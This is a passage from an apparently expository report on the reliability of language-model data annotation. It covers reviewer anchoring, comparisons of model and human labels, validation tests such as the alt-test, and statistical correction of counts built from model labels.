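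Results can also differ between tasks within one company. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested model suggestions with trained annotators at Meta, who labelled comments under social media posts for qualities such as relevance, civility and humour. When the likely answers were ticked in advance, annotators took 12% less time, and their accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% without the ticks. In a second test, annotators who wrote answers to questions about pictures were 23% slower when given a model's draft. They had to read and check several paragraphs, and some of the model's invented details ended up in their answers.

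| Study | Reviewers | What the model supplied | Time compared with unassisted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowd workers | Themes of a quote | 17–68% more |
| Gu and colleagues | Database experts | Facts about an attack | 25% less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained raters | Elements of a story | 65% less (estimated) |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Professional translators | Possible translation errors | 10% less |
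| Riley and colleagues | Professional translators | Possible translation errors | 2–12% less |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained annotators | Labels for comments | 12% less |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained annotators | Draft answers about pictures | 23% more |

### Why the results differ

The obvious difference is expertise. An expert on terrorism data already has a view of what counts as an armed assault before seeing the model's label, while a crowd worker may be learning the categories from the suggestions. But these studies also used different tasks and models, so they can't show how much of the contrast is due to the annotators. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might have resisted the suggestions better. Still, training doesn't guarantee independence. When Riley and colleagues planted false error markings among the rest, translators left 13% of them untouched in Chinese–English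 and 25% in English–German. Most translators accepted a smaller share, but one accepted 79%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers did a task with a definite answer that they could check. They saw tables from company reports and a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly read from the tables by an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

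Workers caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the mistakes that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Reviewers could in principle check all of these answers, but they had to know how. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the task, but it does show that a human reviewer won't always notice an error.

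Beck and colleagues also tested common ways to make reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. Asking workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The workers' attitudes mattered more. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures.

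Translation has no definite answer, so it is a useful test of whether one is necessary. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that, in the data both translation studies used, even the places translators marked as errors matched with an F1 of only 0.51. Suggestions still improved the labels, probably because the model only pointed to possible errors. The translators had to decide whether each one was real and how serious it was, and in the study by Zouhar and colleagues they gave the overall score without any suggestion.

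A model that suggests labels can still lead people to miss what it doesn't suggest. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by garbling some translations and preventing the model from flagging the damage. Translators who had the model's help marked the garbled words more often than those who didn't (71% of cases against 56%), but they were less likely to score the garbled version below the intact one (76% against 86%).

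The translators marked no errors in 88% of the passages where the model had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the model rarely misses an error, but anchoring could also explain the figure. One reason to suspect anchoring is that unassisted translators in the study by Riley and colleagues marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, one of which was a version of the same error-marker. The instructions differed, so this isn't decisive, but it is still risky to treat unmarked passages as checked.

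For the refugee thread, the riskiest design would be to show crowd workers the model's label for each comment. Reasonable people disagree about which label is right, and the workers may not have a clear enough idea of the category to question the model's choice. A safer design would have the model highlight phrases that might be attacks and leave the label blank. The results from Meta suggest that trained annotators can also handle being shown the model's labels for comments, but nearly all of those comments were civil, so an accuracy of 96% is weak evidence of accuracy on the rare difficult ones.

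### Keeping reviewers independent

The simplest safeguard against anchoring is to show the model's answer only after the person has given one. *WhoSaidIt*, the dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo, used this order. If ambiguity remained when a senior expert reviewed a disagreement, the annotator's original label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. The person's first answer is independent of the model's, so the team can always go back to it. However, the study didn't measure how much anchoring this prevented, and people may still defer to the model's answer once they see it. This order also loses most of the time saved by using a model.

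Another option is to show reviewers two conflicting answers, as Yi did with the French medical directories. Schroeder and colleagues proposed showing alternative labels or the model's confidence, but did not test either. The low error rate on Yi's test page doesn't prove that conflicting answers reduce anchoring, because a second pair of models, a second reviewer and a final check also contributed to it.

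A team can measure the anchoring instead of trying to prevent it. It has people label a random selection of items without suggestions, as a blind control sample, while reviewers see the model's labels for the rest. Suppose reviewers choose the model's label on 92% of comments, but people working blind choose it on only 80% of a random 300. Because the sample is random, the two sets are equally hard on average, so the 12-point gap is an estimate of how far the suggestions pulled people. The unassisted groups in the studies by Schroeder and Gu served this purpose, which is why we can compare the two effects.

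The gap alone doesn't show which labels are better, but blind labels can also serve as a standard the model hasn't influenced. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) consider human validation labels essential because GPT-4's accuracy in their tests varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset.

Planting a few false suggestions also helps, because a blind sample measures the suggestions' average influence and can miss one careless reviewer. Riley and colleagues used planted errors to find the translator who accepted 79% of them. Tracking whether people accept more suggestions as they tire or grow to trust the model is less informative. Zouhar and colleagues found no such increase, but someone who relies on the model from the first item won't show one either.

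### Crowd workers who use models unannounced

All of these safeguards depend on the team controlling when its annotators see a model's answer. But crowd workers can paste the task into a chatbot themselves, and they have a reason to, since they usually earn a fixed amount per task. According to Zouhar and colleagues, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West found in 2023 that up to 46% of crowd workers used language models when asked to write summaries. That figure is not an estimate of how many labels come from models today, because it is old and comes from a writing task, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it does for ticking a box.

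Even a smaller share could damage a gold set. If two workers consult the same model about "There goes the neighbourhood", they will probably give the same answer, and their kappa will rise even though they haven't judged the text independently. A model tested against such labels will look more accurate than it is, as GPT-4 did when people had reviewed its suggestions, but here the team doesn't know that a model influenced the labels. A blind control sample also fails if the people labelling it consult a model. Copied labels are harder to spot than copied summaries, because a ticked box has no writing style. Simple comprehension checks won't help much, since a chatbot can probably pass them.

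Zouhar and colleagues suggest that openly offering annotators AI assistance might reduce their undisclosed use of it, though they did not test this. A team that did so would have to accept some anchoring on the model's suggestions, but it would know which model its annotators had seen and what that model had suggested, so it could measure the effect.

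## How model labels compare with human labels

Seeing a model's labels makes annotators more likely to agree with them, so a fair comparison needs human labels from people who haven't seen the model's. A team can then score both sets of labels against a gold set. If it wants a classifier, it can also train the same one separately on each set of labels and see which version works better.

### A matched comparison on TikTok comments

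In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers in this way for a task much like labelling the refugee thread. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that were about immigration. The task was to find comments hostile to immigrants, not those that only criticise immigration policy.

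Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the comments. Three or six workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label went into the gold set. The other 3,800 got one label each and were used as human-labelled training data. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, labelled the entire pool. The researchers could therefore train classifiers on the same 3,800 comments with either human or model labels, and also on model labels for all 24,774 comments outside the gold set.

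Each classifier started from one of four encoders, small language models that have already learned from large amounts of text but not yet from the task. Because results depend partly on chance, the researchers trained every combination ten times with different random seeds. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
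| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Whole pool from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2 did about as well as the crowd workers. The scores differed by 0.004 or less on three encoders, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on the fourth. When GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool, its labels scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than the human labels on three encoders. On german-bert, the human labels scored higher, and the extra model labels lowered the score. It isn't clear why. Qwen3.5's labels did worse than the human labels at equal numbers and about as well when it labeled the whole pool.

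The smaller gaps in this table don't mean much, because the test portion of the gold set contains only about 220 hostile comments. Averaging over ten training runs evens out chance differences in training, but not the effect of which comments ended up in the test. The larger pattern is more reliable. When Hakimi and colleagues also scored the classifiers in a way that gives partial credit where the crowd workers disagreed, GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool came out ahead or behind on the same encoders as in the table.

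The human labels in the comparison came from one crowd worker per comment, and these workers differed a lot. In the main round, the most lenient labelled 16% of comments hostile and the strictest 37%. Trained annotators, or several labels per comment, would have provided a stronger human baseline. But the same six workers also produced the gold set, which should favour classifiers trained on their labels. The gold set seems decent, since an expert who relabelled 120 of its comments without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority on 88%.

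Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored about 3 F1 points higher than classifiers trained on the same number of model labels. Using 11,451 model labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the model's labelling cost less than 70 cents. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which deals with accounting rules, compared training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs with training on 4,930 pairs on which three models agreed. The human labels gave better results for rules that appeared in the training data, and the model labels gave better results for 25 rules that didn't, but all the differences were within the margin of error.

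### Asking two questions instead of one

The TikTok study nearly failed at the start because people couldn't agree on what counted as hostile. In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then split the judgement into two questions:

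1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively?

A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. A new, more carefully screened group of workers reached an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49 with the same written guidelines. That is still low, but most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

Splitting the question also helped GPT-5.2. On the 5,000 comments that people had labelled, it flagged 40% as hostile when asked one question and 28% when asked two, compared with 23% for the crowd. Its agreement with the gold set rose from 77% to 84%. With one question, the model tended to flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, whoever the negativity was aimed at. For example, it flagged 62% of comments about the welfare state with one question and 34% with two, close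 to the crowd's 33%. When the model has to label separately who is being talked about and how, it is less likely to treat an angry remark about a minister as an attack on refugees.

In this study, the answer to the first question would be no for "There goes the neighbourhood", because the annotators and models saw only the comment, which doesn't mention immigrants. Someone who had read the news story would probably answer yes. Models sometimes assume a reference to immigrants that the text doesn't contain. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those, only Qwen3.5 had called the comment hostile. According to the expert's notes, this assumption was one recurring reason.

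It is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the question, because the two prompts also defined the category differently. Under the one-question prompt, opposition to "immigration policies" counted as anti-immigrant, although the researchers wanted to exclude it. The two-question prompt focused on how the comment portrays people, but calls for stricter borders still counted. A better definition might have achieved some of the same improvement with one question.

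The paper's summary also overstates the case by presenting the two-question prompt as the only one that gives model labels an advantage. The claim holds with 3,800 comments, where the one-question labels trailed the human labels on every encoder. With the whole pool, the one-question labels scored between 0.739 and 0.751, beating the human labels on three encoders and falling 0.001 short on german-bert. A team that can afford only a few thousand labels should take great care over the questions in its prompt, but with tens of thousands, quantity made up for much of the loss from using one question.

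### Errors that the averages hide

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and those trained on human labels both wrongly flagged about two harmless comments for each hostile one they missed. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels wrongly flagged about three.

Neither model coped with comments about border control. People called about a third of these hostile, while both models flagged at least 78%, with either prompt and with Qwen3.5's reasoning switched on or off. GPT-5.2 with one question flagged "This border was protected before too", for example, which is a complaint about politicians. Only 51 of the comments that people labelled fell under this topic, so the percentages are rough, and leaving the topic out of the test changes macro-F1 by 0.004 at most. But a researcher counting hostile comments in a debate about borders would get a figure more than twice as high as the crowd's, from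 a classifier with a perfectly respectable average score. (The people who wrote the harmless comments might mind as well.)

The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, depending on the encoder. The share was 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Sending only low-confidence comments to reviewers is therefore less useful. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data rather than who labelled it, since the classifiers trained on model labels used the whole pool, while the others used only 3,800 human labels.

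### Active learning made little difference

Hakimi and colleagues also tested whether choosing comments carefully would make a small number of labels more useful. Each classifier started with 30 labelled comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. They compared four selection rules with random selection, using human labels in some runs and model labels in others.

No rule for choosing comments reliably beat random selection. The best rule picked the comments on which the classifier's prediction had the highest entropy. With human labels, it averaged a macro-F1 of 0.658 over the ten rounds, compared with 0.647 for random selection. The other rules did no better, and one designed to pick varied comments often did worse.

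This is probably due in large part to the filter. Active learning is most useful when relevant items are rare, and here a language model had already removed the nine tenths of comments that weren't about immigration. A team starting from the raw comments might see a larger benefit, but would still have to justify the expense. The 530 human labels cost $44, more than labelling the whole pool with GPT-5.2, and the classifiers trained on the human labels scored lower on three of the four encoders.

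### Is it really a tenth of the cost?

Labelling the pool with GPT-5.2 cost $28, and the 3,800 human training labels cost $316. Hakimi and colleagues therefore estimate that model labelling costs roughly a tenth as much as human labelling.

Both figures leave out the gold set, which a team needs whether people or a model label the training data. Crowd workers labelled all 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents per comment, so the 1,200 gold comments cost about $100. With the gold set and $6 for the filter included, the model-labelled project costs $134. The human-labelled project costs $416, or $422 with the filter.

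Even this comparison is too favourable to the model, because a gold comment takes more work than a training comment. Six workers labelled 250 of the gold comments and three workers labelled the other 950, for a total of 4,350 judgements. The 3,800 training comments took one judgement each, so more than half of the human work went into the gold set. At 5.1 cents per judgement, the gold set cost about $222.

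| What the figures cover | Model labels | Human labels | Model cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels only | $28 | $316 | 9% |
| Whole project, priced per comment | $134 | $416 | 32% |
| Whole project, priced per judgement | $256 | $416 | 62% |

So the saving on this project was between a third and two thirds, not nine tenths. That is still a good deal, particularly as the money bought more than six times as many training labels and people did not have to read thousands of abusive comments.

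The saving also grows with the size of the job, since the gold set doesn't have to grow with it. On a small job, most of the money goes into the gold set used to check the model's labels. At about a tenth of a cent per comment, GPT-5.2's labels for 100,000 comments would cost $108, compared with about $5,100 for one human label per comment. With a $222 gold set on each side, the human project would cost about 16 times as much.

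### Tasks where model labels fell short

Models have done worse at marking names in a text than at recognising hostility. Universal NER is a project in which volunteers mark the names of people, places and organisations in many languages. For *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three models the guidelines the human annotators had used. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average F1 of 0.497 when scored against a human annotator, while two human annotators scored 0.741 against each other.

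The models marked too many names in some cases and too few in others. In one set of English sentences, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, apparently because it included generic mentions of organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did. They also did not apply some details of the guidelines, such as a rule that geopolitical entities count as organisations rather than places.

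These results are closer to a minimum than to a fair estimate of what models can do. Two of the three models were cheap versions, all three date from 2025, and Blevins and colleagues deliberately did not try to improve the prompt. But the task is also harder than it sounds, because the White House is an organisation when it announces a policy and a place when someone holds a meeting there. Human annotators also agree less on places and organisations than on the names of people.

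Models have more trouble with labels that depend on a theory. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students and three open models label sentences from TED talks. The scheme distinguishes expressions of feeling (Affect), assessments of people's behaviour (Judgement) and assessments of things (Appreciation). A senior researcher's labels served as the gold set. The models did fairly well on Affect, with an F1 of 0.73 to 0.74, but reached only 0.26 to 0.32 on Judgement. They missed around four in five sentences that contained Judgement, and labelled many of those Affect.

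The students had trouble with the same category. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one chose Judgement and the other Appreciation. The models' labels agreed with the senior researcher's better than the students' did in all three categories. For Judgement, the models' alpha was between 0.23 and 0.33, and the students' was 0.16. That comparison is a little unfair to the students, because their figure also includes their disagreements with each other and they were working in a foreign language. Still, the model labels were better than the available human labels, though Imamovic and colleagues consider neither kind reliable enough to train a classifier.

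Models also did poorly at labelling ethnographic text. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, asked seven models to record features of rituals from 567 descriptions of cultures around the world. On the main set of 115 features, the best average F1 was 0.41. A single expert had supplied the reference labels for nearly all of these features, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have matched them. Two people had labelled six further features, all about moving or singing in unison, and on these the best model averaged 0.54.

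### Which tasks suit a model

Pangakis and Wolken best show how widely the results can vary. They used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science studies, choosing password-protected datasets so that the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. The median F1 was 0.707, which most teams could accept. But the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, and on nine tasks the model either missed more than half of the true cases or was wrong about more than half of the cases it flagged. Rewriting the prompts helped only slightly.

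Newer models would do better on many of these tasks. Which tasks are easy and which are hard seems less likely to change, because the same pattern appears in studies of later models.

Models do best when the text states the answer. GPT-4 did well on tasks that resemble summarising, but poorly when it had to guess the rest of a conversation or use cultural knowledge, such as to tell national, racial and religious identities apart. In the anthropological texts, the best models scored above 0.60 when judging whether a ritual was a funeral or involved dancing, but below 0.30 when judging how much psychological discomfort it caused. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, where the papers state many of the answers, the best model agreed with people on 79.9% of answers, slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

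The form of the question also affects how well models label. Goodall and colleagues found that models were far less likely to recognise a feature that was present when they had to choose among several options than when they answered yes or no. The models also did worse on longer texts. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), a model working without training examples did worse than trained classifiers on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of a word like "place" will also get some labels wrong when a scheme has its own conventions, as Universal NER does.

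How well human coders agree with each other also helps predict how well models will agree with them. Nakamura and colleagues split their 14 political science tasks in half. In the half where the three human coders agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and nearly all the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other half, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. In both halves, crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

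Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. This goes too far for the second half, where the human coders barely agreed with each other, so matching them is weak evidence of quality. The three coders also worked without training or discussion, so that they knew no more than the models. A trained team would probably agree more often and set a higher standard. A task that people find easy also isn't always easy for a model. Two people agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92) on whether the participants in a ritual sang in unison, but the best model reached an F1 of only 0.75.

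When a large language model's labels aren't accurate enough, a team with enough human labels may be better off training a small classifier on them. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4 with one such classifier, BERT, an encoder from 2018. GPT-4 outperformed BERT on 18 of the 27 tasks when BERT was trained on 250 human labels. With 1,000 labels, BERT did better than GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data.

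None of these features lets a team predict how well a model will do on a particular task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* covers tasks from 24 papers, and its researchers could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were plain enough for a model that had not been trained on the task. Performance can vary widely even on the same texts. GPT-4 scored 0.811 for one category and 0.259 for another on one collection of political speeches, and the difference showed only when its labels were compared with the human ones.

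## Using a small human sample to test and correct model labels

Nobody can predict how well a model will label a particular dataset, so a team needs some human labels to check the model's against. About a hundred are often enough to decide whether the model could replace an annotator. With human labels for a few hundred randomly chosen items, the team can also correct the figures it calculates from the model's labels.

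### The alternative annotator test

An F1 of 0.73 isn't enough to tell whether a model is good enough, because a human annotator wouldn't match a gold set perfectly either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares models with individual people. Its test, called the alt-test, needs at least three annotators to label the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items.

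Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and the model each label the same 100 comments about the refugees. The team first leaves out Anna and, for each comment, calculates the share of the other annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with Anna. If Ben, Carla and the model all chose "hateful" and Anna didn't, the model scores 1 and Anna 0. The team then counts the comments on which the model scored higher and those on which Anna did, adding ties to both counts.

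Say they tie on 75 comments, the model does better on 10 and Anna does better on 15. The model did at least as well on 85% of the comments and Anna on 90%. Because the model is so much cheaper, it may fall short of her by a certain margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students and 0.2 for experts. A t-test shows whether the gap between Anna and the model is reliably smaller than the margin:

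t = (0.90 − 0.85 − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of comments and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single comments, about 0.5. With a margin of 0.2, t is −3, which is very unlikely to be luck, so the model counts as beating Anna. With a margin of 0.1, t is −1, which could easily be luck, so the model doesn't count as beating her. The team repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, using a stricter threshold because it is running several tests, and counts the wins. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

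Beating an annotator therefore means not being much worse, and the result depends heavily on the margin. With the same labels, the model in this example beats Anna if she is an expert but not if she is a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed nearly everywhere when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A team should choose the margin before it sees the results.

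Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. But a model can pass by mostly giving the most common label. In one dataset, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed easily, while better models that used more of the scale failed. They also offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. A team looking for hate speech would need this version, since a model that never flags anything will tie with Anna on most comments.

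### When annotators barely agree

The alt-test uses the other annotators as its standard, so it becomes unreliable when they disagree with each other. Inconsistent annotators make it hard to show whether the model or the human it is compared with matches them better, so even a good model can fail, and Calderon and colleagues expect a model to fail in most such cases.

A useless model can also pass. With two possible labels, the model and Anna tie whenever Ben and Carla disagree, because any label matches exactly one of them. If the model and all three annotators label at random, the model and Anna will tie on about 75 of the 100 comments and each win about half of the rest. The gap between them will be close to zero, so the model will nearly always pass with a margin of 0.2, and nearly half the time with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass against weak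 annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and, if agreement is low, to use a smaller margin and more items.

Several of the same researchers have since developed *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a version for projects in which different people label different items, as crowd workers usually do. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if its labels raise disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

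This test has the same weakness. If the human alpha is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. If the human alpha is only 0.1, it may fall by 0.09, almost to zero. Replacing one of three labels with a random guess makes two of the three pairs of labels random, so alpha falls by about two thirds, from 0.1 to 0.03, which is within the limit. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models started to pass when alpha was below 0.1, and recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

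They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47%, though trying more methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on a hate speech dataset.

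Omar and colleagues checked the test's results on one set of images for which they knew the right answers. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. Most labelling projects don't have known right answers, and in those a pass means only that the model is about as good as one more person from the same pool. The test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, and a model that passes for the whole pool can still fail for one social group.

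### How label errors distort findings

A model can pass either test and still lead a researcher to a false conclusion, because a finding depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

Suppose the team wants to know whether hateful comments became more common after the town announced its plan, and the true share was 20% both before and after. The model finds 90% of the hateful comments in both periods, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones before the announcement and 15% afterwards. The error rate rises because people now argue more about border control, a topic on which models flagged far too much in the TikTok study. The team will therefore see hateful comments rise from 22% to 30%, although the true share has not changed. This happens even though the model's labels are 90% accurate over the two periods, and labelling more comments would only make the false rise look more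 certain.

Even when the model's error rates are the same in both periods, they shrink the measured change. Suppose the true rate of hateful comments rises from 20% to 30%, and in both periods the model finds 80% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The measured rate then rises from 24% to 31%, a difference of 7 points instead of 10, which the team may miss if the dataset is small.

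Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Different models also make different errors, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that a study's finding may therefore depend on which model the researcher picks.

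### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues, whose literature search found little concern about such mistakes, also measured how common they are. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

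The researchers then split the texts of each task into two groups in many ways, for example into Conservative and Labour manifestos, or into tweets with and without the word "Trump". This gave them 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group than the other. They tested every hypothesis with the original human labels and with the models' labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the two results differed.

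| Result with model labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (smallest) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models. It varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour with some models to more than 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

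These numbers don't apply directly to a study done today. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were limited to 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so current ones would probably do better. The 31% also includes conclusions counted as wrong because of a small change in p-value, such as from 0.04 with human labels to 0.06 with model labels.

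The study also treats the original human labels as the truth, so where a person made a mistake and the model didn't, the model's label is counted as an error. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier than labeling a real dataset. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Choosing a prompt to get a result

A dishonest researcher can exploit the variation between models and prompts. When human labels showed no difference between two groups, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant one in 94% of cases by choosing from the models and prompts they had tried. They could hide a real difference in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%.

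They write that this takes only a handful of rephrased prompts, but their figures also depend on having 18 models to choose from, some so small that a reviewer might object to them. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in about 70% of cases and hide a real one in 68%. A reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell that the researcher tried forty others, and rerunning that prompt will give much the same result.

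The usual protection against this kind of selection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. It works poorly here because researchers can secretly test prompts on an existing model before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the prompt and the analysis, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that researchers can't tune the prompt to that model before registering it.

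They tried this with 20 models, 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and two questions to which they knew the answer. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which they did about half the time. When a combination gave a false result on one model, the false result did not recur on the next model in 74% of cases for the first question and 73% for the second. In a preregistered trial on a newly released model, six of seven false results disappeared.

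The food figure probably overstates how well the method works. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. Chance alone often moves such a count by five, so some of the results that disappeared were probably due to luck. The method also does not help with honest mistakes, since the next model may well misread border control comments in the same way.

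### What predicted wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues also looked for warning signs. The most practical one is a p-value close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, because a few wrong labels can then change the conclusion. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels showed a false difference in up to 70% of cases. But conclusions were often wrong far from the threshold as well.

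The risk of a wrong conclusion depended more on the task than on the model's accuracy on it. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Making the prompt longer or adding examples made almost no difference on average. This is compatible with the ease of manipulation, because rephrasing a prompt can flip a particular result even if no style of prompt is generally safer. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation, so no checklist based on them would have identified most of the wrong conclusions.

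Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the errors either, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had removed the disputed texts in many tasks, leaving perfect agreement. A more useful finding is that models that did well on the alt-test could still produce wrong conclusions. The alt-test measures how well a model matches people on the average item, so a model can do well on it even if its errors are concentrated in one of the groups a researcher wants to compare.

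### Correcting a count

If a team has human labels for a random sample, it can measure the model's error and subtract it. Suppose the model flags 30% of 100,000 comments as hateful. The team draws 500 of the 100,000 comments at random, and people label these carefully without seeing the model's labels.

| | People: hateful | People: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hateful | 100 | 50 | 150 |
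| Model: not hateful | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The model raised 50 false alarms and missed 10 hateful comments. It therefore flagged 40 comments too many, or 8% of the sample. The correction adds the average difference between people and model to the model's rate for all the comments:

corrected rate = 30% + (110 − 150) / 500 = 30% − 8% = 22%

To find the margin of error, the team gives each sampled comment a value: −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 if the model and the people agree. The standard deviation of these 500 values is 0.337, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.337 / √500, or about 3.0 percentage points. (The model's rate for all 100,000 comments adds almost nothing to this.)

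People found 110 hateful comments among the 500, which also gives an estimate of 22%, but without the model's labels the margin of error would have been 3.6 points. The labels reduce it by showing whether the sample is typical. If the sample had by chance contained 165 flagged comments instead of 150, people would probably also have found too many hateful ones. The team knows that the model flags 30% of all comments, so the correction would remove most of that excess.

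Without correction, the team would report 30%, with a margin of 0.3 points. That figure would appear ten times as precise as the corrected one but would be wrong by 8 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method that also works for medians and regressions. The method makes no assumptions about the model, so its margin of error is valid even when the model is bad, though a better model gives a narrower margin.

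The simple correction can be worse than having no model at all, however. In the example, it would give a wider margin than the human labels alone if the model got more than about 18% of the comments wrong. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

estimate = λ × (model's average over the unsampled items) + average of (human label − λ × model label) over the sample

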